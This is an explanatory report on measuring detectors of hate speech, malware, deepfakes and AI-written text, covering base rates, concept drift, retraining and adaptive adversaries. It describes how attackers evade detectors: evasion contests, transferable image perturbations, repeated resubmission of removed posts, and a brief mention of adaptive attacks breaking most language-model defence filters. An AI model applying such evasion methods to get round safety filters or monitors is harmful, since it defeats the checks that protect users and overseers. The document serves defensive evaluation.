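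Plain accuracy is an even worse measure when the target is rare. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to find hateful posts on the social network Bluesky. The model was 97.7% accurate on 133 hand-labelled posts, but only three of those posts were hateful. It found one of the three and wrongly flagged a satirical post. A program that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate.

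Models also differ in which error they tend to make. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared models on advertising safety and found that Google's Gemini models favoured recall and GPT-4o favoured precision. It recommends using AI as a first filter, with people checking the results. Larger models do not always have higher recall. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review, cites a test on 150,000 Reddit comments in which small models trained for the task had 25.7% higher recall on average than larger models given only instructions.

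### What platforms measure

Platforms can check precision directly by sampling what they have removed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that its reviewers label a sample of the posts it acted against and count how many broke the rules. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram in the first half of 2026.

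These figures are consistent with the arithmetic. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Its whole system, including human reviewers, therefore has a false positive rate of roughly 0.1% or less, at least fifty times lower than the detector with a 5% rate. A 0.1% rate would still mean 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts.

A platform can reach precision near 90% more easily if it lets more violations through, and Meta doesn't publish its recall. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook removed 3.4 million hateful posts in early 2025, the fewest since 2018, while Meta reported fewer mistakes. A stricter detection threshold would reduce both removals and mistakes, but Meta had also changed its policies, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the change came from the detectors.

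The overall precision is also a poor guide to precision on hate speech. Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam in the same period, more than a hundred times the number of hateful posts. If the precision figure includes spam, even a very high error rate on hate speech would hardly affect it.

A platform has to sample posts its detectors did not flag to estimate how much violating content they miss. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that makes this affordable. A classifier guides the sampling, in which each post has a known probability of selection, and a language model labels the selected posts. Weighting each labeled post by one divided by its probability of selection corrects for oversampling suspicious posts.

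The labeller's own false positives then become the main difficulty. If 0.7% of posts break a rule and the labeller has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, it will label about 1.7% of a random sample as violations, more than double the true share. A standard correction recovers the true figure:

true share = (labelled share − f) / (r − f)

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of f. If the labeller's false positive rate were 1.5% and the platform assumed 1%, the corrected share would be about 1.2% instead of 0.7%. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that it would begin using AI to help measure prevalence. It also attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected how people labelled the samples.

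## Why do malware detectors decline after release?

Malware detectors decline because software keeps changing after their training ends. Criminals write new programs and disguise old ones, operating systems gain new functions, and ordinary developers adopt new tools. A detector relies on features that separated malicious from harmless files in its training period, but some of those features later vanish from malware or become common in harmless software. Researchers call this change *concept drift*, and it can make a detector worse even if the files still come from the same app stores and malware is as common as before.

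*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoumniBot, an Android trojan that scrambles its manifest, the file in which an app lists its components and the permissions it requests. A detector that reads the manifest then loses some of the information it uses. Malware families (groups of closely related programs) also come and go. Of the 1,380 families in the paper's collection, only ten appeared in every year it covers from 2013 to 2024.

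### How a random split reveals the future

Many researchers have tested malware detectors with *k-fold cross-validation*. They shuffle the files and divide them into k equal parts, often ten. They train the detector on all but one part, test it on the remaining part, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Shuffling ignores dates, so the detector trains on files that appeared after many of the files it is tested on.

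Suppose a collection from 2024 contains 100 malicious apps from two invented families, Heron and Magpie. Heron has 50 apps from January to June and 10 from July to December. Magpie first appears in July and has 40 apps. For simplicity, suppose the detector catches every app from a family it trained on and misses all others.

| Split | Malware in training | Malware in test | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
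| Random halves | 30 Heron, 20 Magpie | 30 Heron, 20 Magpie | 100% |
| By date, at 1 July | 50 Heron | 10 Heron, 40 Magpie | 20% |

The random split puts Magpie apps in both halves, so the detector is trained on the family before being tested on it. Nobody could have trained a detector that way on 1 July, because Magpie did not exist yet. The 100% is a fair estimate for more apps from the same year, provided that someone has already collected examples of every family. Users of a detector released on 1 July would have experienced the 20%.

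### TESSERACT

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much such choices had inflated the published scores of Android malware detectors. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They then rebuilt or reran three published detectors:

- Drebin looks for features such as permissions and suspicious function calls, and gives each one a weight.
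- MaMaDroid models the order in which an app calls Android's built-in functions.
- A neural network, later known as DeepDrebin, uses the same features as Drebin.

They describe two sources of error. *Temporal bias* comes from splits that ignore dates. *Spatial bias* has nothing to do with geography; it comes from an unrealistic share of malware in the data. To avoid both, they set three constraints on an experiment:

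1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. Within each test period, such as a month, the malware and the harmless files must come from the same dates. The same should hold for the training data.
3. The share of malware in the test must be close to its share in actual use.

Estimates of the share of Android apps that are malware ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10%. The table shows each detector's F1 with 10% malware in both training and test data.

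| Test design | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation, all dates mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Both detectors do worst in the last row, the only one that meets all three constraints. The cross-validated detectors also had about twice as much training data, which may explain a little of the difference.

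#### A test that cannot show a decline

MaMaDroid's original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99, in a test where 86% of the apps were malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues approximated that proportion by using 90% malware in both training and test data. MaMaDroid's F1 was 0.97 when the training and test sets mixed apps from different dates, and 0.96 when it was trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, so it seemed to decline very little. But a program that flags every app would score 0.95 on such a test, so a detector could get much worse with little change in its F1.

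MaMaDroid's F1 falls from 0.97 in the original type of test to 0.32 in the realistic one, but how much of that drop is due to the dates and how much to the malware share depends on which we correct first. Correcting the malware share first lowers F1 by 0.14, and then correcting the dates lowers it by another 0.51. In the reverse order, correcting the dates lowers F1 by only 0.01, and correcting the malware share lowers it by 0.64.

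#### A false signal from different years

The second constraint prevents a detector from scoring well by telling old apps from new ones. The hypothetical deepfake detector used a similar shortcut when it learned to tell two JPEG settings apart. Suppose a researcher takes malware from an archive that ends in 2014 and harmless apps from a store's 2016 catalogue. Any function that Google added to Android in 2015 will appear only in the harmless apps. A detector can then score well by treating new functions as a sign of safety, but it will miss new malware that uses them.

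In the third row of the table, the test malware is newer than the training malware, but MaMaDroid's F1 is still twice as high as in the realistic test. Sorting the malware by date therefore doesn't make the test realistic if the harmless files come from another period.

#### Area under time

A single score for two years of test data hides when the detector failed. Pendlebury and colleagues instead compute the score separately for each month and then summarise the curve by its *area under time* (AUT):

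AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

Here f is any metric from 0 to 1, f(xₖ) is its value in test period k, and N is the number of periods. A detector that scores 1 in every period has an AUT of 1. If F1 is 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in four successive months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.45, and the AUT is their mean, 0.583.

Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for the neural network. Drebin and the neural network had scored about the same in cross-validation. Drebin did better than the neural network for the first few months, so the neural network was the better choice only for an operator who planned to leave the detector unchanged for a long time. An operator who replaces the detector every three months should compute AUT over three months.

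Most of the errors were missed malware. Drebin failed to flag 3,851 malicious apps, more than half of those in the test, but wrongly flagged only 965 of about 65,000 harmless ones. MaMaDroid missed nearly four-fifths of the malware and raised just 274 false alarms. Both tended to classify unfamiliar malware as harmless, whereas detectors in the ASVspoof contest on fake speech had tended to mistake unfamiliar genuine recordings for fakes.

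Part of the decline came from a badly placed cut-off between malicious and harmless apps. Training MaMaDroid on equal numbers of each raised its AUT from 0.32 to 0.53 without any newer data, but it also raised false alarms from 274 to 4,160. The same kind of adjustment barely helped the neural network, whose AUT rose from 0.64 to 0.65.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study in *TESSERACT*. Using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, they again found that the two biases could greatly inflate performance. Drift was less pronounced in the Windows programs and PDF files they also examined.

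### Twelve years of Android apps

LAMDA, the collection built by Haque and colleagues, covers a much longer period. It contains 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, and 369,906 of them are malicious. Haque and colleagues trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year to test the detectors on apps from the same years. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a widely used program that combines many decision trees. The figures for later periods are averages over the years in each period.

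| Test apps from | F1 | Recall | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014, months held back | 97.5% | 98.3% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 1.9% | 0.74 |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 35.9% | 1.3% | 0.78 |

As in TESSERACT, the detector missed far more malware but raised no more false alarms. The false positive rate had fallen, which left room to lower the threshold and catch some of the missed apps. But a lower threshold could not restore the original performance, because the AUC had also fallen sharply.

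The yearly results are more uneven than the steady decline suggested by the F1 column. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat in 2019–2022, and dropped again in 2024. The last drop is hard to interpret because LAMDA has only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025. At the average false positive rate, the detector would raise about 580 false alarms on the 2025 apps, so its F1 for that year would be only about 7% even if it caught all 23 malicious apps.

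Those two years make up a quarter of the 2018–2025 average. If the detector's F1 was close to zero in both, it averaged about 63% in the other six, slightly better than in 2016–2017. The AUC was also slightly higher in the later period. There is therefore strong evidence that performance dropped substantially within a few years, but little evidence that it kept falling after that.

The size of the decline also depends on the dataset. On API Graph, an older set of Android apps, the same type of detector fell from an F1 of 86% on apps from 2013 to 67% on apps from 2014, then averaged 68% over 2015–2018.

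### Twelve weeks, and the files that antivirus products missed

Over shorter periods, a detector with plenty of recent training data may hardly decline. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 3.2 million files from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. The files include Windows programs, Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs. The training set covers 52 weeks from September 2023, and the test set covers the next 12. Half the files in each set are malicious.

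A LightGBM detector had an AUC of 0.9969 on the later files. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 94.5% of the malware. Joyce and colleagues did not publish a score for a random split, so the exact effect of the date change is unknown, but it can't have lowered the AUC by much, because the maximum is 1.

A longer test found a moderate decline. *AsmRAG* (2026) divided test files from June 2023 to December 2024 into four periods. The F1 score of a detector based on the earlier EMBER work fell from 0.948 in the first period to 0.905 in the last. The score of the paper's own detector, which compares a file's code with that of known malware, fell from 0.968 to 0.951. These drops are much smaller than those in the Android studies, but the studies differ in file types, training data and length, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

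Joyce and colleagues also assembled a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first. When VirusTotal scanned the files again at least 30 days later, enough products flagged them for the researchers to label them malware. The researchers ran the same detector on these files mixed with the harmless files from the main test, and the area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722.

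That comparison exaggerates the difference, because malware made up half of the main test but only 2% of this one. AUC does not depend on the malware share, and it fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542. This means the chance that the detector rates a random harmless file as more suspicious than a random malicious one rose about fifteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.6%. The challenge files are much harder, although the detector still ranks most of them above most harmless files.

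The challenge set is a poor test of ageing because its files come from all 64 weeks, including the training period. A better test of new malware uses 2,709 test files from 75 families that were absent from the training set. When these files were mixed with the same harmless files, the detector's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.8992. If the two kinds of malware were equally hard to detect, this score should have been lower than the one on the challenge set, because malware made up only 0.9% of the mixture. It was much higher, so a new family was less of an obstacle for this detector than whatever had caused antivirus products to miss the challenge files.

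Identifying a malware sample's family is harder than detecting that it is malicious. The EMBER2024 family classifier identified the right family for 68% of the later malware. *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset* (2022) reports at best about 63% accuracy on samples from after its cut-off date. In *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware described in experts' technical reports, one method's accuracy was near 3% with a cut-off in 2020 or 2021 and 76% with a cut-off in 2022. These results matter to analysts who respond to an attack, but a detector can block a malicious file even if it gets the family wrong.

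TESSERACT, LAMDA and EMBER2024 leave out files on which antivirus products gave weak or conflicting verdicts. Such files made up about 13% of the apps in TESSERACT's source. All the detectors would probably do worse if the tests included them.

### Microsoft's malware prediction contest

A well-known Kaggle malware contest, which ended in 2019, is weaker evidence about malware detectors than its name suggests. Microsoft asked entrants to predict whether a Windows computer was likely to encounter malware, given its current state, rather than whether a file was malicious. The data covered 16.8 million devices. Esnaashari and Moradi (2025), in *Predicting Vulnerability to Malware Using Machine Learning Models*, note that the data deliberately over-represented infected machines, and that patches and new operating systems complicate the task by changing the machines over time.

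A reply in the forum thread *Advice on Microsoft Malware Detection kaggle competition* says the test data came from a much later period than the training data. The reply gives no dates and does not say whether the public and private test items came from different periods.

Later research did not always split the data by time. In *Predicting Malware Attacks using Machine Learning and AutoAI*, Sokolov and Herndon used a random split of the training data because the contest's test labels were not public, and they reached 69% accuracy. They also recreated a 2019 method by Onodera, who had chosen features that improved predictions on later data. It reached only 65% on the random split. This may be because features that stay useful over time help less when the training and test data cover the same dates, or because the recreation was imperfect.

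### Does retraining restore performance?

A detector doesn't have to stay unchanged for two years, so Pendlebury and colleagues tested three ways to limit the decline of Drebin and MaMaDroid. The first updated the detectors every month, adding every new app to the training data with its correct label. The second also updated them monthly but used *active learning*, which adds only the apps whose classifications are least certain. The third never updated the detectors but let them abstain, setting uncertain apps aside for a person to inspect.

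| Strategy | Apps labelled | AUT for F1, Drebin | AUT for F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| Label the least certain 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| Label the least certain 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| Label the least certain 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |
| Abstain when uncertain | 0 | 0.717 | 0.280 |

Retraining works, and labelling a small share of the apps gives most of the improvement. Labelling 1% of the apps gave Drebin more than half of the improvement it got from labelling all of them, and labelling 5% gave it 85%. Labelling more than 25% gave Drebin no further gain and MaMaDroid hardly any.

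Even complete monthly retraining recovered only about 70% of what each detector had lost from its cross-validation score of 0.91 or 0.83. New malware still had up to a month to spread before the next update, and the early updates used less training data. Some later periods may also be harder for any detector. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) suggests checking this by training a second detector on data that includes some samples from the test periods. If that detector also does worse in a later period, outdated training data can't be the whole explanation.

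#### The cost of labels

Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, the 709 labels would take nine days over the two-year test, and the 3,589 would take 45. Labelling everything would take 900 days, longer than the test. Real workloads would be larger because the apps in the study were only a sample. A store that receives 100,000 new apps a month would need more than twelve days each month to label 1% of them.

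Antivirus verdicts are cheaper, but they take time to become reliable. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their collection in 2016 partly because verdicts on an app take about a year to stabilize. Their simulated updates therefore used more accurate labels than an operator would have had at the time. An operator who relied on first-day verdicts would have labeled the EMBER2024 challenge files as harmless in the training data, teaching the detector to miss the same files that other products had missed.

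Waiting for better verdicts makes the training data older. EMBER2024 rescans files at least 30 days after their first submission before labelling them, and its last query for each file comes at least 90 days after submission. A detector trained on the same schedule would always lack about the latest three months of files.

#### The cost of abstaining

Abstaining needs no labels for training, but it moves work to human reviewers and delays decisions. Drebin set aside 10,283 apps, about one in seven, which would take a reviewer 129 days to inspect at 80 a day. Its AUT rose to 0.717, almost the same as active learning achieved with 709 labels, which took less than a tenth as much human work. However, abstaining can hold back a suspicious app on the day it arrives, while a label only helps with later apps.

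For abstaining to help, the detector must also be uncertain when it is wrong. MaMaDroid set aside 3,595 apps, yet its AUT fell from 0.317 to 0.280, probably because it was confident about much of the malware it missed. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, abstaining raised its AUT from 0.527 to 0.683. However, it set aside 24,390 apps, about a third of those it was given.

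## What changes when the people being detected adapt?

People who adapt to a detector choose its inputs, so its errors no longer depend on chance alone. Malware detectors already get worse because of changes that weren't meant to evade them. An *adaptive adversary*, someone who changes what they produce in response to the detector, can cause a much larger drop. In a 2025 contest on Android malware, a standard detector caught 77% of the malicious apps as collected, but only 4% after they were deliberately altered.

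An ordinary test set can't reveal a drop in performance caused by opponents adapting, because they made its fakes or malware before the detector existed. It doesn't include anything they would try after being caught.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

A contest score is an average over fixed items. For a detector f, items x₁ to xₙ with true classes y₁ to yₙ, and a loss ℓ,

average loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

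Now suppose that the maker of item xᵢ could have submitted any version from a set A(xᵢ). This might be every variant of a malicious program that still does its job, or every rewording of an AI-written essay that keeps its content. The *worst-case loss* counts the version that the detector handles worst:

worst-case loss = (1/n) Σ max over x′ in A(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ)

If opponents may leave an item unchanged, then A(xᵢ) includes xᵢ itself. The maximum loss over A(xᵢ) is then at least the loss on xᵢ, so each term in the second sum is at least as large as the matching term in the first. This means the worst-case loss is never smaller than the average loss. Allowing more kinds of change can raise the worst-case loss but cannot lower it.

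Real opponents may be much less effective than the worst case. A clumsy change can even make an item easier to detect, so the loss in use may be smaller than the average loss.

### One success is enough

An offender often needs only one version of a post to get through. Suppose a detector has a recall of 95%, and offenders can alter a removed post and try again. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of k versions passes is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. That is 5% for one version, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

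If 100 such offenders each stopped after one success or twenty failures, on average they would submit about 1,283 versions and 64 offenders would succeed. The detector would still have caught 95% of the versions, so an operator who tracked recall per submission would see nothing wrong.

The 64% assumes that the detector catches or misses each attempt independently. A detector might instead recognise what all versions of a post have in common, catching every version from 95 offenders and missing every version from the other five, in which case trying again wouldn't help. But an offender who learns from each failure can do better than independent guesses. If attempts are independent, suspending an account after three removals would cut the 64% to 14%, provided that the offender can't open another account.

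### Deploying a detector changes its data

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this response as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting items. Contestant sees the rule and may alter an item, at a cost, before submitting it. Contestant receives +1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection. Turning a rejection into an acceptance therefore gains 2, so Contestant does it only if some change that would get the item accepted costs less than 2. Jury's goal is to classify each item correctly as it was before any change. The paper's opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books at home because that number predicts success. Parents who know the rule can raise the number by buying books that nobody reads.

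The same thing can happen to a spam filter. Suppose a website flags posts based on how many links they contain. It has collected 1,000 honest posts, 250 each with zero, one, two and three links. It has also collected 100 spam posts, 25 each with five, six, seven and eight links. Each link removed lowers a poster's payoff by 0.5, so nobody will remove more than three.

| Flag posts with at least | Recall, collected posts | False positive rate, collected posts | Recall after posters respond | Honest posters who must edit |
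|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 links | 100% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 4 links | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 links | 100% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 links | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

A contest on the collected posts would rank the strictest rule last, even though it is the best rule after everyone responds. It then makes no errors, because spammers would have to remove at least four links, while honest posters need to remove only one or two. But half of the honest posters have to edit their posts. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the expected cost to people who deserve acceptance the *social burden*. Here it averages 0.375 per honest poster.

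Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for learning a nearly optimal rule when the costs of gaming have a simple form, such as a price per book or per link. They tested it on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a model of what each change would cost a spammer. The method beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming and large errors in the cost model. They also prove that when costs are arbitrary, even approximating the best rule is computationally hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to finding a rule that is only locally best.

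Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, cover any model whose use changes the data it meets. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with settings θ, and define its *performative risk* as its average loss on that distribution:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over items z drawn from D(θ)

A contest tests a model on data that existed before anyone deployed it. In performative prediction, deploying a model with parameters θ changes the data distribution to D(θ). Strategic classification is the special case in which D(θ) results from each person's best response to the model.

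Operators usually deal with changed data by retraining. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data that results from deploying it produces the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and the data is not too sensitive to changes in the model. With a strongly convex loss, the stable model is also close to the best one.

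A simple cut-off judged by its errors doesn't meet these conditions, so retraining can settle on a poor rule. Suppose the website starts by flagging posts with five or more links. Three-quarters of the spam moves to four links, so retraining lowers the cut-off to four, which would catch all the spam in the new data. Spammers respond again, and half the spam now gets through with three links. Because 250 honest posts also have three links, lowering the cut-off to three would add 250 false alarms on the current data to catch 50 spam posts. Retraining therefore leaves the cut-off at four, and the website keeps missing half the spam.

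### Contests with live attackers

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which ran every year from 2019 to 2022, let people attack detectors directly. In the first contest, entrants altered malware so that it still worked but got past machine-learning detectors. In 2020, the organisers added a track for building detectors. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) announced separate tracks for malware and phishing pages, and CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports that the fourth contest dropped malware.

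The 2020 contest had three target detectors. One was a public model trained on EMBER, a predecessor of the EMBER2024 dataset, and the other two came from entrants. The organisers chose malicious files that all three detectors caught, so recall on the original files was 100% by design.

CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that about 60 people registered and five got a working file past at least one detector. The detectors checked files 5,654 times in all. *Against All Odds* (2020), by the Braunschweig team that won the defence track, reports that the team's detector withstood various attacks by independent attackers. The detector combined several different classifiers with a defence that tracked earlier submissions.

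The winning attackers, Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, earned the maximum score by getting every file past all three detectors, so even the winning detector had zero recall on their altered files. An operator may have to worry more about the most skilled attacker than about the typical one, especially if that attacker sells the result to others. Ceschin and Botacin had an advantage that few criminals have, because one of the three detectors was their own.

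CUJO AI also uploaded ten of the original files and the winners' altered versions to VirusTotal. The antivirus products' average detection rate fell from 79% for the originals to 62% for the altered versions. The winners had not aimed their changes at these products, which may be why the drop was much smaller. Some products missed an original file but flagged its altered version.

### Altered videos and images

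Facebook's deepfake contest had no live attackers, but researchers attacked the winning models afterwards. According to Meta AI's announcement, teams from Oxford, Singapore and Munich found ways to cause false positives and false negatives. The announcement gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how serious the weaknesses were.

*Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (2020) stress-tested the top three entries on 100 fake and 100 genuine clips from the contest. It distinguishes *white-box* attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the detector, from *black-box* attacks, in which the attacker alters clips to fool one detector and then tries them on another that the attacker has not seen.

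Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, measured both kinds of attack on detectors of AI-generated images. For each of 4,800 genuine and 19,200 generated images, they searched for small changes that would push detectors towards the wrong answer. In their main results, each colour value could change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

With full access to the detectors, the attacks reduced the AUC of all seven they targeted to between 0.00 and 0.05. Black-box attacks, developed against the other six detectors without access to the one being tested, still reduced that detector's AUC to between 0.02 and 0.36. Random noise of the same maximum size lowered AUC by at most 16% on average across the sizes tested, compared with 65–87% for the black-box attacks, so most of the loss came from changes chosen to fool the detectors and not from poorer image quality.

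Attacks aimed at one detector transferred mainly to detectors of similar design. The winning entries in Facebook's contest were all built on the same family of neural networks, EfficientNet, so an attack on one would probably have worked on the others, even though a ranking would list them as separate options.

Eddoubi and colleagues published their altered images so that others can test new detectors. They tried them on five independent ones:

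| Detector | AUC, original images | AUC, altered images |
|---|---|---|
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The best detector on the original images ranked fourth on the altered ones, and every AUC fell. The AUC could fall far below 0.5 because the researchers made genuine images look generated as well as making generated images look genuine. An ordinary forger controls only the fakes, so the lowest values exaggerate what such a forger could achieve.

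A test closer to a forger's situation ran 50 generated images through two commercial detectors, before and after the images were altered. Sightengine's detector caught 33 of the originals and none of the altered versions, while Hive's caught 30 and 22. Neither flagged any of the 50 unaltered genuine images. Fifty images are too few for precise rates, but Sightengine's drop is far too large to be chance.

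The published images are a fixed test set. Their makers optimised them against seven known detectors, and nobody will revise them when a new detector detects them. For Eddoubi and colleagues, therefore, a large drop on the benchmark shows that a detector is fragile, but a good score doesn't show that it is robust. Ordinary processing also weakened the attacks. Saving the altered images as JPEGs at quality 75 cut one detector's relative loss in AUC from 98% to 55%, but another's only from 87% to 83%.

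Filters and other defences that guard language models have also done much worse under adaptive testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke most of the twelve defences it tested more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### How much real offenders adapt

Many attacks in research use gradients, calculations from inside a model that show which small changes would alter its answer fastest. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found no sign that anyone had used gradients in a real attack. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector had classified with low confidence. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had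 used tricks known for decades.

This is good evidence that crude methods are common and that they work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. A page altered skilfully enough to look clearly safe would not have been among the uncertain cases, and an attack that nobody notices doesn't enter an incident database. Apruzzese and colleagues considered whether real attackers compute gradients and concluded that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

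Attackers may also be unable to query the detector as freely as a researcher can. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam system as having several layers, the first of which are meant to block mass attempts such as repeated probing. Because the outcome depends on more than one layer and isn't immediate, a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detectors, which outsiders normally can't query at all. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for the absence of gradient attacks in practice.

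But attackers can adapt without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one. In the 2021 phishing contest, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject and needed just 320 and 608 queries. A platform that reveals its decisions through removals may allow a persistent offender that many queries.

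Total effort, including people's time, is a better measure of how hard an attack is than the number of queries alone. The team with 320 queries submitted its solution last and the team with 608 submitted first, so the winners may have saved queries by spending more time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. Much of the evidence on effort also predates AI agents that can run long series of trials unattended, which would reduce the work that persistent attacks require from people.

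### What a robustness figure must specify

A statement that a detector "catches 78% of malware under attack" means little unless it specifies the attacker's knowledge and budget. Knowledge includes whether the attacker knows which features the detector uses and its internal settings, and whether the attacker sees its decisions or its exact scores. The budget should include the number of queries, the size of the permitted changes and the time spent. Readers also need to know whether altered items must still work, and whether the attacker designed the changes for this detector or for another.

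As with any recall figure, the false positive rate belongs in the statement too.

The 2025 Android contest specified what the attacker knows and may change. *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* (Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues) describes three tracks, two on deliberate alteration and one on change over time. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) gives the rules. In the first track, the attacker knows which features the detector reads, can query it without limit and sees its confidence scores, but may change only 25, 50 or 100 of about 1.5 million features. In the second, the attacker knows neither the model nor its features, and must alter the app itself without breaking it, changing at most 100 features. Both tracks exclude any detector with a false positive rate above 1%.

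The table shows second-track results from *Malware Detection on ELSA-RAMD Track 2*, a page on Wizwand, which collects benchmark scores.

| Detector | False positive rate | Recall, no attack | Recall, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 77.7% |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 3.8% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.2% | 35.8% |

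The training apps dated from 2017 to 2019 and the test apps from 2020 to 2022, so the recall without an attack already includes any loss from ageing. Ageing and every other difficulty together lowered Drebin's recall by at most 23 points, and the attack lowered it by another 74.

DeepTrust's performance barely dropped, but that result applies only to this attack. The organisers gave entrants the evaluation code, so teams could test their detectors against the attack before submitting. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute DeepTrust's resistance to its sequence of differently trained networks, which makes its responses harder for an attacker to predict. An attacker who knew that design and targeted it might do better than the contest's standard attack.

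Choosing a detector by its worst-case results can also be a mistake if few offenders adapt. C-PCT did far better than Drebin under attack, but its recall was 18 percentage points lower on unaltered malware. If a share s of the malware a store receives has been altered as in the contest, Drebin's recall is 77.3% − 73.5%·s and C-PCT's is 59.2% − 23.4%·s. Drebin therefore catches more malware when s is below about 36%, despite its recall of 4% under attack.

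## Do AI-text detectors keep their accuracy outside the test?

Most detectors of AI-written text become less accurate when the text comes from a new language model, covers a new subject or has been edited, though a few of the best have kept nearly all of their accuracy. The causes are harder to separate than for malware or hate speech because a change of source, the passage of time and deliberate evasion tend to occur together. New language models appear every few months, and anyone can ask one to write in a different style.

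### What the detectors measure

Some detectors are classifiers that developers make by training a language model, such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa, on texts labelled as human or AI-written. The classifier learns whatever separates the two groups, which may be word choice, sentence rhythm or a habit of one AI model. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, gives an extreme example from a contest to distinguish AI-written solutions from human ones. All the training problems were mathematical, and the label "Final Answer:", a habit of DeepSeek-R1, was a strong sign of AI. The label occurred at a rate of 93.6% in the training data but never in the test data, 84% of which covered other subjects, mainly business. A classifier that scored an F1 of 0.97 on validation data scored 0.69 on the test.

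Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability, based on the words before it. The *perplexity* of a text of n words is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

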